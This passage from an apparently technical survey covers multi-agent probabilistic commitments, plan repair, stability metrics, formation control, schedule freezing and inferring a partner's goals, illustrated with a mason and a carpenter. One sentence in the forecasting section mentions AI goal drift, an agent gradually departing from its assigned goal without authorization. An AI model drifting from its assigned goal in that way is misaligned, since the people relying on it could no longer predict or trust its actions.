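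Taken literally, this rule has a loophole. Suppose the mason has promised a probability of 0.5, and the lintel is equally likely to come on Tuesday or Wednesday. He could meet the promise by planning to build only if it comes on Tuesday, or by planning to build only if it comes on Wednesday. But if he waits to see whether the lintel comes on Tuesday and then adopts whichever plan excuses him, he will never build. The loophole closes if a new plan must give the carpenter at least as good a chance, from then on, as the old plan would have. The mason can always satisfy this requirement by keeping the old plan.

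#### How much freedom the provider keeps

Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated Mars rover that had promised to leave an area by a deadline, with a probability that rose as the deadline approached. The rover was unsure at first what rewards it would find. It earned about two to three times as much reward when it revised its plan as it learned more, within the limits of its promise, as when it kept to its first plan. A third method, which works out in advance what to do after every possible discovery, gives the best results in principle, but even a tiny problem with three rocks produced roughly 100 million cases.

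A provider can also keep more freedom by promising less. In one of Durfee and Singh's simulations, a robot could open a gate for a human partner, using switches that sometimes failed. The best probability to promise was about 0.75 when the robot revised its plan along the way, and about 0.9 with the other two methods. The weaker promise left the robot more plans to switch to.

The stated probability can also include the chance that the agent will change its mind. In another of their examples, the switch always works, but half the time the robot finds that reaching it will be very unpleasant. If the robot has promised to open the gate for certain, it must go anyway and ends up with −5.01. If it has promised a probability of 0.5, it can go only when conditions are good, and it ends up with −0.81 in the bad case. The mason who would leave for any outside offer above 22 could likewise promise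 the opening with probability 0.73. But he must set that limit when he makes the promise, and not lower it when an offer of 20 arrives.

Good faith is harder to define when the provider learns that it misjudged the world. A robot that discovers it dislikes a place can still go there, but a mason who discovers that his supplier is unreliable may no longer be able to offer the chance he promised. Durfee and Singh left this problem open. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) requires the promised probability to hold in every environment the provider might be facing. If the mason thinks his supplier is on time either 90 per cent or 60 per cent of the time, and considers the two equally likely, he may promise only 60 per cent, even though the average is 75 per cent. This rule protects the carpenter from the mason's mistakes about his supplier,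 but a carpenter who needs 70 per cent will turn down a promise that would probably have been good enough.

### What the recipient does with the promise

The recipient has to build the promise into its own plan, including what to do if the condition fails. *Coordinating Highly Contingent Plans*, by Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, gives an example with two agents, A and B, who want the highest combined reward. Each has a safe action worth 100. A can instead try an enabling action, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time and is then worth 1. B can instead try a risky action, which can earn 10,000 only if A's enabling action has already succeeded. In that case the risky action succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 8,000.

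| A's action | B's action | Expected team total |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 200 |
| Enabling | Safe | 100.8 |
| Safe | Risky | 100 |
| Enabling | Risky | 6,400.8 |
| Enabling | Risky if A succeeded, otherwise safe | 6,420.8 |

If each agent looks only at its own rewards, both play safe and the team gets 200. As in the stag hunt, neither can improve the total by switching alone. Goldman and colleagues found that their negotiation method, which improves commitments step by step, leaves the total at 200 if the agents begin with no commitments.

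Under the reliance condition, B should build on A's success only if its probability q is at least 100/8,000, or 0.0125. A's actual chance of success is 0.8, which is 64 times that threshold.

The team needs a higher probability than B does, because A also gives up a safe 100. The expected total is 8,001 × q, which reaches 200 when q is about 0.025. At any probability between 0.0125 and 0.025, B does better on average by building on A's promise, but the team would be better off if A had never made it.

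These thresholds assume that B must choose before it knows whether A succeeded. If B finds out first, it can take its safe action when A fails, which adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the total at A's actual success rate. The team's threshold then falls to about 0.013.

Goldman and colleagues' agents promise an action without stating a probability. B's planning program still represents A's action with a stand-in that can fail, so B has a plan ready if it does. A's program adds an artificial reward for keeping the commitment, since A would otherwise pursue its own reward of 100.

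### Promising to keep something true

The commitments described so far are *achievement commitments*, in which the provider promises to bring something about. In a *maintenance commitment*, the provider promises that something already true will stay true until time T with probability at least q. The mason might promise to leave his scaffolding up until Friday so that the carpenter can use it.

Researchers had found maintenance commitments much harder to coordinate around than achievement commitments. *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) showed that the difficulty lies with the recipient, not in the provider's planning as earlier researchers had assumed. The provider's constraint is almost the same for both kinds of commitment, but the recipient knows the probability only for time T and has to guess what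 will happen before then.

For an achievement commitment, the recipient can safely assume that the condition will become true at T and no earlier. If the mason finishes the opening on Wednesday instead of Friday, the carpenter's plan still works, and he may be able to improve it. The recipient can lose value by planning this cautiously, but never more than the difference in value between having the condition true throughout and never having it true.

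The matching assumption for maintenance, that a condition which fails before T will fail at once, isn't cautious enough, because a later failure can do more harm. The worst time for the mason to take down the scaffolding is Thursday afternoon, when the carpenter has carried everything up and is about to start.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a walker in a corridor whose positions run from 0 to 14. The walker starts at position 5, has 15 steps, and earns 1 for each step it spends at either end. A gate stands just before position 0. If the gate stays open, the walker can reach the near end in 5 steps and earn 10. If the gate never opens, it can walk to the far end in 9 steps and earn 6.

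First suppose the provider promises to open the gate by step 9. The walker heads for the far end and earns 6. The gate opens at step 4, so the walker could have earned 10, but it does no worse than it would have without the gate.

Suppose the gate is open at the start, but the provider doesn't guarantee that it will stay open until step 7. The walker assumes that the gate will close at once and takes a step towards the far end. When it sees that the gate is still open, it concludes that the gate will stay open until step 7 and turns back. The gate closes at step 6, when the walker is right in front of it. Reaching the far end would now take 19 steps in all, so the walker earns nothing. It would have earned 6 by ignoring the gate.

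Zhang and colleagues tried several other ways for the recipient to guess when the condition might fail, and none worked reliably for maintenance. In a second simulated task, having the provider state the probability at two earlier times as well as at the deadline helped much more. This greatly reduced the recipient's losses from maintenance commitments, but made less difference for achievement. A carpenter who needs the scaffolding until Friday should also ask how likely it is to be there on Monday and Wednesday. The mason gives up some freedom by answering, because he must then meet all three probabilities. The analysis covers conditions that change at most once, so it doesn't directly apply to scaffolding that goes up and down all week.

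### Finding a good promise with few questions

A provider generally prefers to promise a low probability and a late deadline, and a recipient wants the opposite. If they share interests, they should choose the promise with the highest combined value, but neither knows enough about the other's work to calculate that value. Witwicki and Durfee's 2007 method started with a set of possible promises and gradually adjusted their times and probabilities.

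Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2021) proved in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* that the agents need to consider only a few probabilities for each deadline. As q rises, the provider has fewer plans to choose from, and each further increase reduces its value by at least as much as the last. The recipient gains at least as much from each increase as from the last, because it can ignore a weak promise and build its plan around a strong one. The graph of the provider's value against q consists of straight segments, and the combined value along any segment is highest at an end. The best promise is therefore at a corner of the graph, where the provider would have to start delivering in a different way, for instance by paying a second supplier.

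The provider then offers the recipient a short list of promises and states how much it values each one. The recipient adds its own value for each promise and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose the mason offers Wednesday with probability 0.5, which he values at 9, or Friday with probability 0.9, which he values at 7. If the carpenter values these at 4 and 8, the totals are 13 and 15, so he picks Friday.

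To write the menu, the provider considers several possible descriptions of the recipient's situation. It adds one promise at a time, choosing the one that most improves the expected result. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-item menu built this way achieves at least 75 per cent of the expected value of the best possible two-item menu. In their tests, it came very close to the best.

The experiments used 50 randomly generated problems in each of two settings. In the first, the provider could open a gate for a recipient in a corridor. The corner method left about 10 probabilities to consider per deadline, while an evenly spaced grid needed about 37 to do comparably well. The second setting was based on the video game Overcooked. A chef promises to put a chopped tomato on a plate while watching a pot that may boil over, and a waiter delivers it while trying to stay near a customer. The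 corner method left about 5 probabilities to consider in this setting, compared with 28 on the grid.

| How the chef and waiter coordinated | Combined result |
|---|---|
| No promise, and no food delivered | 0 |
| A randomly chosen promise | 14.5 |
| A menu of two promises | 99.6 |
| A menu of five promises | 99.8 |
| One planner controlling both and seeing everything | 100 |

The kitchen may have suited the method unusually well. In the corridor problems, even the best promise achieved only 90 per cent of what a single planner could, and a random promise achieved 82 per cent. The method also depends on the provider stating its values truthfully. A self-interested mason could exaggerate the trouble an early deadline would cause him.

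### Was the stated probability honest?

Good faith depends on the mason's policy, but the carpenter sees only the outcome. One failure tells him little about whether the mason's figure was honest, since an honest promise of 0.8 fails one time in five. If the mason's real chance of delivering was only 0.6, a failure was twice as likely, but that is weak evidence that he lied.

The carpenter has to look at many promises to judge whether an agent is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80 per cent of the promises it made with probability 0.8 came true, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose he wants to distinguish a mason who delivers 80 per cent of the time from one who claims to but delivers only 60 per cent. He distrusts anyone who delivers 6 or fewer times out of 10, or 35 or fewer out of 50. The table assumes that each delivery succeeds or fails independently.

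| Number of promises | Chance of distrusting the honest mason | Chance of trusting the overconfident one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 38% |
| 50 | 6% | 5% |

A single carpenter will rarely see 50 promises from the same mason, so carpenters would have to pool their records. *Promises Kept, Promises Broken* develops a measure of how well an agent has met its past commitments. The measure takes time into account, and agents can adjust it to their own preferences.

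A good overall record can still mislead. A mason who keeps all his small promises and breaks the few large ones could deliver 80 per cent of the time. His failures may also share a cause, such as one bad supplier, so the carpenter may learn no more from 50 promises than from a handful of independent ones.

The definition also sets only a minimum, so a mason who always delivers but promises 0.5 is acting in good faith. The carpenter, who needs at least 0.6, then makes the adjustable frame and misses the better result. He has reason to check for promises that are too low as well as too high. He can also look at what the mason does before the deadline. If the mason still hasn't ordered a lintel on Thursday, the carpenter can doubt the promised 0.8 without first tracking 50 promises.

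## Revising a plan with the least harm to others

Suppose the mason has promised the carpenter a 90-centimetre opening, and his supplier then runs out of the lintel that fits it. The mason can't carry out his plan as it stands. He could discard it and work out the best way to build the wall from where things are now, which computer scientists call *replanning*. Or he could keep most of the plan and change the part that failed, which they call *plan repair*.

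How an agent revises its plan matters to others because the new plan can make theirs fail. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) lists other agents' actions, along with outside events, among the reasons plans fail during execution.

### Starting afresh or mending the old plan

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the one it replaces. They measured the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ by counting actions:

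d(π, π′) = actions in π but not in π′ + actions in π′ but not in π.

If the mason replaces one action with another, the distance is 2, because one action is removed and one is added. The smaller the distance, the more *stable* the new plan. Fox and colleagues built a repair method on an existing planning program, LPG, and compared it with replanning from scratch. Repair produced more stable plans and could do so more efficiently.

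Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, repeated the comparison on about 700 problems. Their tests also disrupted plans halfway through, whereas Fox and colleagues had changed only the starting situation. They used LPG and their own program, SHOPFIXER, which works with plans that break large tasks into smaller ones. SHOPFIXER records which earlier step each task depends on. When something goes wrong, it finds the first task that can no longer go ahead, returns to the larger task it belonged to, and replans from there, keeping the earlier parts of the plan.

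Both programs stayed closer to the old plan when they repaired it than when they started afresh. Repair was also faster with SHOPFIXER. With LPG, it was clearly faster in only one of the three kinds of problem. In the other two, repairing and starting afresh both usually took about 0.02 seconds, so there was little time to save. Repair is not guaranteed to be faster in general, since in the worst case changing an existing plan is as hard as making a new one.

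A repaired plan may also be worse than a fresh one. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) say in *Plan Commitment* that repair tends to do better in practice when finishing quickly is not the main aim. When finishing quickly is the main aim, the agent has more reason to look for a new plan regardless of the old one.

### Why counting changed actions can mislead

The mason has a longer lintel in his yard, so he could widen the opening to 110 centimetres, which replaces one action. He could also keep the opening at 90, but this replaces five actions: he would order the lintel from another supplier, hire a van, fetch the lintel himself, lay the garden wall while he waits and work on Saturday to catch up.

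The carpenter has already cut his frame to a width of 90, but nobody relies on where the mason buys his lintels or when he lays the garden wall. Suppose the mason loses 0.5 for each action he replaces, and the carpenter loses 12 if the width is wrong.

| New plan | Actions replaced | Distance from old plan | Loss to mason | Loss to carpenter | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the opening to 110 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
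| Keep 90 and fetch another lintel | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The plan that changes one action does five times as much harm as the plan that changes five, even though it looks five times closer to the original. These losses are illustrative, but the one-change plan will still do more harm whenever the action it changes matters far more to a partner than the other five matter to anyone.

A revised plan can harm others even when its distance from the original is zero. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, point out that the measure ignores the order of actions. If the mason planned to build the north wall and then the east wall, and he swaps them, his new plan contains the same actions, but the carpenter arrives with a frame for a wall that hasn't been built. Patrón and Birch instead compare plans as ordered lists, much as programmers compare two versions of a file, and also compare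 the situations in which the plans are expected to end. On their scale from 0 to 1, swapping the steps of a two-step plan gives a difference in actions of 0.5.

Goldman and colleagues object that the count treats every changed action as equally different, so replacing a truck with another truck counts as much as replacing it with a boat. They prefer a measure based on data compression, which treats two plans as similar if a compression program can store both in little more space than one alone.

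These measures describe similarity better, but they still leave out who relies on what, and better search doesn't fix that. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents the first method guaranteed to find a new plan at the minimum distance from the old one. Such a method would always choose the wider opening if it compared the mason's two options using the original count.

### Replanning around commitments

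The mason could protect the carpenter more directly by making the promised width a goal of his new plan. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) describes replanning as solving a new problem under constraints left by the old plan. An agent that starts afresh has no such constraints. An agent that wants a similar plan tries to keep its old actions, while one that wants to respect its commitments tries to preserve the facts its partners depend on.

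These constraints have to be optional, because the change that spoiled the old plan may have made some of them impossible to meet. The planner therefore adds each one as a *soft goal*, which it may miss at a penalty, and looks for a plan that solves the new problem with the smallest total penalty. For the mason, the soft goal would be an opening 90 centimetres wide by Friday. He could then change suppliers, working days and methods without penalty, as long as he met that goal.

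Talamadupula and colleagues tested whether keeping old actions also keeps most commitments. In their simulated warehouse, forklifts and transport vehicles carry packages from shelves to packing stations. Packages sometimes fall off, and vehicles sometimes break down and need a tow truck to take them to a garage. The researchers generated 48 problems with 1 to 12 packages to pack. They used the same planning program on every problem, first to find a plan quickly, then to keep as many old actions as possible, and finally to keep as many commitments as possible.

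Each approach did best on its own measure. Replanning without constraints was faster by orders of magnitude, while trying to keep the new plan similar to the old one took an extremely long time even on small problems. No approach made plans much longer than the originals, although an agent that cared only about length would do best to replan from scratch. Surprisingly, the plans that kept the most old actions generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made from scratch.

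Talamadupula and colleagues offer two explanations. Even the most similar plan has to differ somewhere, and the few actions it drops may be the ones that partners depended on. The remaining actions may also no longer serve their purpose. For example, the mason can still arrive on Friday, mix his mortar and put up his scaffolding as planned, but without a lintel the carpenter gets no opening.

The slowness of the similarity approach is consistent with the finding that repair can be fast, because Fox and colleagues' program modified an existing plan, while the warehouse planner started a new search each time and compared the results with the old plan as it went. The warehouse commitments were also somewhat artificial. The researchers counted every fact of four kinds in the old plan, such as a forklift holding a package, and gave each the same penalty. In a real warehouse, partners would rely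 on only some of these facts, and some would matter much more than others. The experiment is good evidence that similarity is a poor substitute for keeping commitments, but it doesn't measure how much harm a commitment-keeping planner would prevent.

A revised plan that is similar to the old one also leaves a site manager who approved the old plan with less to check, and the mason with less to explain. This is a reason to prefer the most similar plan among those that keep the same commitments.

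### When partners haven't said what they rely on

To set penalties, the mason must know what the carpenter relies on. Babli and colleagues consider agents that share some equipment but communicate very little. When an agent makes a plan, it tells the others something about it. They base their own plans on that information but don't tell the agent what those plans are.

In one example, agent A has to take a package by van from one city to another. It tells agent B that the van will be in the second city at time 500, and B plans to use it to carry the package on to a village. Only vans can use the village roads. Then A's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a different village. A new driver is free in the first city, where there is also a truck.

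If A takes the truck, it delivers the package at time 354, as before. If the new driver first walks to the village and fetches the van, A delivers at 442. The truck plan is closer to the old one by Fox and colleagues' count, with a distance of 10 compared with 14 for the van plan. But under the truck plan, B finds no van at time 500 and loses 368 time units retrieving it. The van plan delays A by 88 time units and doesn't delay B, because the van still arrives before B needs it.

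A doesn't know about B's plan, so Babli and colleagues have it try to use the same vehicles, drivers and places as before. They compare each new action with the old action it most resembles:

difference = 1 − shared features / all distinct features.

The features are the kind of action and the objects involved. An object replaced by another of the same type counts as half shared. Suppose A loads the same package with the same driver in the same place, but onto a different truck. The actions share 4.5 features out of 6, so the difference is 0.25. The new plan's distance from the old one is the average difference across the new plan's actions. In the example, the distance is 0.40 for the van plan and 0.57 for the truck plan, so A chooses the van.

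If the original van has broken down but another is available, the two scores are 0.55 and 0.57, and A takes the other van. B's plan then fails, but B can switch to the new van almost at once. A's choice is right, but the scores are so close that a slightly longer detour could reverse it.

By reusing the same equipment, A is still only guessing what others need. This works here because B relied on the van, but if B had relied on the driver being home by evening, A would have needed to protect that instead. Babli and colleagues ran 60 randomized trials with two agents in logistics, planetary rover and robot navigation problems. They report that their method caused fewer revisions among the agents when failures were avoidable and could reduce lost time when they weren't. However, they used different planning programs for replanning, stability repair and their own method, so some of the difference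 may come from the programs rather than the methods.

### Vehicles that stay close to their announced paths

A vehicle in formation has to revise its plan continually as it and its neighbours move. Dunbar and Murray (2006), in *Distributed receding horizon control for multi-vehicle formation stabilization*, showed how it can do this while staying predictable enough for its neighbours to coordinate with it.

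In *receding horizon control*, a vehicle plans its path for the next T seconds, follows the plan for a much shorter time δ, and then plans again for the next T seconds. If one computer planned for every vehicle, the paths would fit together automatically, but the calculation and communication would soon become too heavy. Dunbar and Murray's vehicles each plan only their own path, as follows:

1. At the start, each vehicle plans a path on the simple assumption that its neighbours apply no control.
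2. It follows its plan for δ seconds. During this time it sends its neighbours an *assumed path*, which is the rest of its current plan with a short extension towards its place in the formation. They send it theirs. (Strictly, the vehicles send the controls they expect to apply, and their neighbours calculate the paths.)
3. All the vehicles measure where they and their neighbours are, and replan at the same moment. Each treats its neighbours' assumed paths as if they were certain, and looks for the path that best keeps the formation without too much speed or effort.
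4. At every point, the new path must lie within a distance of δ²κ of the vehicle's own assumed path, where κ is a constant chosen by the designer. The vehicles then return to step 2.

The bound in step 4 makes the assumption in step 3 safe. A neighbour is replanning too, so it will rarely follow the plan it announced exactly, but it can't deviate far from it.

#### Why frequent replanning does no harm

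Dunbar and Murray prove that the vehicles reach the formation, or come close to it, by following the total cost of all their plans from one update to the next. In simplified form, the change in this total is at most

−aδ + bδ².

The first term is the progress the vehicles make in δ seconds, and a grows with their distance from the formation. The second is the error, including any caused by neighbours that depart from their assumed paths. Progress outweighs error when the interval is short enough. For example, if a = 1 and b = 2, an update every second could let the total rise by as much as 1, but with an update every quarter of a second, the total must fall by at least 0.125.

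As the vehicles approach the formation, *a* shrinks towards zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof therefore shows that they reach a small region around the formation and stay near it, but not that they settle exactly into place. A designer who wants a smaller region has to make the vehicles update more often.

A similar calculation limits how far a vehicle can drift from its original plan. Over the whole horizon it replans about T/δ times and moves its path by at most δ²κ each time, so it ends up at most

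(T/δ) × δ²κ = Tδκ

from where it first said it would be. The table uses a horizon of 10 seconds and κ = 0.5, with distances in metres. For comparison, the last column gives the greatest drift if the vehicle could move its path by half a metre at every update, however often it updated.

| Time between updates (δ) | Updates in 10 seconds | Greatest change per update | Greatest total drift | Greatest drift with a fixed half-metre bound |
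|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 | 2 m | 10 m | 2.5 m |
| 1 second | 10 | 0.5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 20 | 0.125 m | 2.5 m | 10 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 100 | 0.005 m | 0.5 m | 50 m |

Replanning more often makes a vehicle harder to rely on under the fixed bound but easier under Dunbar and Murray's, because halving the interval between plans cuts each permitted change to a quarter. This result doesn't conflict with the earlier model of a team, in which partners should revise less often, because every revision in that model harmed each partner by the same amount, whether the change was large or small.

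#### What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

The proof requires each vehicle to have an exact model of how it and its neighbours move. All the vehicles must replan at the same instant, communicate with their neighbours, and start from positions where a suitable plan exists. Their paths must stay within some limit, and the time between updates must be short enough. Choosing a larger κ loosens the bound but shortens the longest permitted interval between updates.

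Requiring the vehicles to stay close to their first plans makes them predictable, but it also makes a poor start hard to correct. If the first plans are sluggish and the vehicles give a lot of weight to staying together, each will tend to remain sluggish because it expects its neighbours to be. Dunbar and Murray suggest that a longer update interval, which loosens the bound, might improve the early response but worsen convergence.

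In the simulations, the vehicles converged well without the bound, and even when they updated less often than the theory requires. The conditions therefore guarantee good behaviour but aren't always necessary for it. This weakens the practical case for using the bound in a simple formation, though a partner for which a mistake would be serious may still want the guarantee.

### Freezing the near part of a schedule

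A factory that recalculates its production schedule every week can harm its suppliers in the same way the mason harms the carpenter, because the suppliers have already bought materials for the old schedule. Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986) and Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) studied this problem in production planning. A common remedy is to *freeze* the near part of the schedule, which means the firm keeps its orders for the next few weeks fixed but continues to revise later ones.

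Freezing helps suppliers, but it leaves the firm with orders based on old information. Suppose a housebuilder buys window frames from the carpenter every week. Each week it updates its estimate of how many frames it will need in a given future week, and the estimate rises or falls by 8 on average. The carpenter buys timber in the second-last week before delivery and cuts it in the last. Each frame added to or dropped from the order costs him 1 in the week he buys and 2 in the week he cuts. The housebuilder loses 1 for each frame too many or too few on delivery day. If the weekly changes are independent and normally distributed, an order frozen for n weeks is off by 8√n frames on average.

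| Weeks frozen before delivery | Loss to housebuilder | Loss to carpenter | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 0 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

In this example, the two firms together do best with a two-week freeze, which covers exactly the period when a changed order would cost the carpenter money. A longer freeze makes the housebuilder's orders less accurate without helping the carpenter further. The best length also depends on how much a wrong order costs the housebuilder. If each missing or surplus frame cost the housebuilder 3, the total loss would be 24 with no freeze, 32 with one week and about 34 with two, so it would be better to let the orders change and compensate the carpenter.

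The frozen schedule, the soft goals and the vehicles' bound all let an agent revise its plan while limiting or penalising departures from what it has announced. A freeze forbids changes to the near weeks of the schedule and freely allows changes to later weeks. The vehicles' bound also allows larger changes farther ahead, but the limit rises gradually. A neighbour's position one update from now can differ from its assumed path by at most δ²κ, but its position ten updates from now can shift by up to ten times as much before that time arrives. Soft goals can work the same way if the penalties rise as the date approaches, much as the carpenter's loss rises once he has started cutting.

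A limit is suitable when a partner's work becomes useless beyond a certain error. If a frame can tolerate an error of one centimetre, the carpenter needs the opening to stay within that centimetre, and a small penalty for missing it won't make the frame fit. A penalty is suitable when losses grow gradually, and it lets an agent break its word when keeping it would do more harm.

A strict limit can be dangerous when something unexpected gets in the way. Dunbar and Murray's basic method doesn't prevent collisions, and they explain that adding this protection requires more care at the start. Each vehicle must begin by assuming collision-free paths for its neighbours, and the limit must apply from the first plan onwards. Otherwise a vehicle might be able to avoid another only by leaving the path it has committed to stay near.

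## Forecasting a partner whose goal may change

A vehicle that announces its path and stays near it is easy to forecast. Many agents announce nothing, or change their goal without telling anyone, so their partners have to infer their goals by watching them. If the carpenter arrives on site and sees the mason carrying bricks away from the north wall, he needs to know whether the mason has started on something else and whether the mason will be back in time.

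### Reasoning back from actions to goals

An agent that plans starts with a goal and works out which actions will achieve it. An observer can run the same reasoning backwards, which researchers call *inverse planning*. The observer assumes that the agent is acting sensibly for some goal and asks which goal would make its actions sensible. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

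The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The middle term is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way in these surroundings. For example, a mason working on the north wall might well fetch bricks from the yard but is unlikely to carry them into the garden.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether people reason like this. They begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards the same destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next goal. Each explanation corresponds to one of their models:

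- In the *fixed-goal* model, the agent has one goal throughout, and any detour is noise.
- In the *switching* model, the agent may change its goal after any action.
- In the *subgoal* model, the agent may want to visit some other place on the way to its final goal.

They also tried a simple rule that uses only the agent's last move and predicts that the agent is heading for whatever it moved towards.

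In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated how likely it was that the alien had each goal in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach the same goal between one and four times from different starting points, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

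The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with the participants' average ratings. A perfect match would be 1.

| Model | Current goal | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model failed when an alien turned towards a different goal. In one case, the alien went round the wall although the gap offered a shorter way to B, so people thought it was probably heading for A. When it then turned towards B, people changed their answer at once, but the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely because it gave the early steps as much weight as the latest one. The last-move rule failed just before the turn. The alien's latest steps fitted A and B equally well, so the rule rated them about the same, while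 people took the earlier detour into account and rated A nearly twice as likely. On most paths all the models gave similar answers, so the last-move rule did almost as well as the switching model overall.

The subgoal model did badly in the second experiment because it assumed a single overall goal for each path, so it couldn't infer that an alien's goal had changed along the way.

In the third experiment, some of the aliens made a detour through the same square every time, wherever they started. People inferred that such an alien meant to visit that square, and predicted that it would do so again. The switching model had trouble with these aliens because it represented each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, and so predicted more arbitrary changes. The carpenter could make the same mistake about a mason who leaves the wall every morning to collect mortar.

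An observer therefore has to decide what kind of explanation suits the agent as well as which goal it has. Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model explained the paths, and in every experiment the model that explained them best also came closest to people's judgments. This suggests that participants chose a kind of explanation to fit the behaviour they saw. However, the experiments measured how closely the models matched people's judgments, not how often people are right about a real partner.

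### How much one odd action should count

Suppose the carpenter is 90 per cent sure that the mason is working on the window (goal A) and gives the remaining 10 per cent to a garden wall (goal B). He then sees the mason carry a load of bricks into the garden, which is four times likelier under goal B. If the mason's goal can't change, the carpenter's belief in A becomes

0.90 × 1 / (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 4) = 0.69.

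If the goal can change, the carpenter must first allow for the chance that it has done so since he last looked. Here the revision rate h is the chance, per step, that he switches between the two goals. At h = 0.10, the probability of A before the carpenter sees the bricks is

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82,

because the mason either had goal A and kept it or had goal B and switched. Seeing the bricks then reduces this to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18 × 4) = 0.53. At h = 0.30, the same calculation gives 0.66 before the bricks and 0.33 after.

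The same load of bricks leaves the carpenter fairly confident in A, undecided, or inclined to think the mason has moved on, depending on how changeable he thinks the mason is. The table extends the example to the next action, which is either four times more likely under B, as the load of bricks was, or four times more likely under A.

| Assumed switching rate (h) | Belief in A after the first odd action | After a second odd action | After an action that fits A instead |
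|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

A carpenter who assumes the mason changes goals often notices a real change sooner, but he also takes longer to regain his confidence if the mason was only lending a neighbour some bricks.

The gap widens as the carpenter's record of the mason grows. Suppose he started with even odds and has since seen ten actions that each favoured the window by four to one. If he rules out switching, he would need to see ten equally strong actions favouring the garden to return to even odds. If he assumes that h is 0.10, two would lower his belief in the window to 0.28. Under that assumption, he can never be more than 90 per cent sure of what the mason will want at the next step, however long the mason has been steady.

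Baker and colleagues' participants seem to have taken a position between these. Their switching model has a parameter γ that runs from 0, where goals never change, to 1, where an agent's past actions give no information about its present goal. (With two goals, γ = 1 corresponds to h = 0.5.) The model matched people's judgments of the current goal best at γ = 0.25, so people expected goals to last but not indefinitely. When people looked back over a path, the best value was 0.65, perhaps because being asked about earlier goals made them more inclined to think the goal had changed.

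### How far ahead the forecast reaches

The carpenter also needs to know what the mason will be doing next week. If b is his present belief in A and he sees nothing more, his forecast for the next step is b(1 − h) + (1 − b)h. Subtracting one half from this gives

(1 − 2h) × (b − ½).

Each step therefore multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5, the chance level with two goals, by 1 − 2h. At h = 0.10, a belief of 0.90 becomes 0.82 after one step, 0.76 after two and 0.63 after five.

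With the earlier payoffs, the carpenter needs a probability of at least 0.6 to rely on the mason. How many steps ahead he can plan depends on what he needs. If he only wants help lifting the frame into place on a particular day, the mason only has to be working on the window that day, even if he spent the previous days in the garden. If any interruption would spoil the work, the mason must keep to the window throughout. The table starts from a belief of 0.90.

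| Switching rate (h) | Shrinkage factor per step | Longest lead time if A must hold on the day | Longest lead time if A must hold throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 13 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 6 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 step | 1 step |

Being more certain of the mason's present goal helps only a little. At h = 0.10, if A must hold on the day, a carpenter who knows that the mason is working on the window today can forecast 7 steps ahead, compared with 6 for a carpenter who is 90 per cent sure. He gains more by checking again later, since each new observation restores some of the certainty lost since the last one. If the partner is an AI agent, h would also have to cover goal drift, the agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal without any authorized change.

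The formula also covers the mason who alternates weekly between two houses. For him h is 1, so 1 − 2h is −1, and the forecast switches from one goal to the other at each step but remains just as certain.

### Noticing that a partner has given up

When a partner has promised something, the observer already knows what the goal should be and only has to judge whether the partner is still pursuing it. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, developed a method for this. It compares the debtor's actions with those of an agent taking the shortest route to the promised result, and flags an action as wasted if it fails two tests:

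1. The action increases the estimated distance to the goal. Planning programs have quick ways of estimating this distance, but the estimates can be wrong.
2. The action isn't one that an agent would be expected to take next to reach the nearest *landmark*. A landmark is something that must be true at some point in every plan that works. A parcel that travels by air, for instance, has to be at the airport and later inside the plane.

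The method classifies the commitment as abandoned if the wasted actions make up more than a fraction θ of the debtor's actions so far. The creditor chooses θ, which leaves room for the debtor to do other things. The method also does so if an action has made the goal impossible, for example by destroying something irreplaceable.

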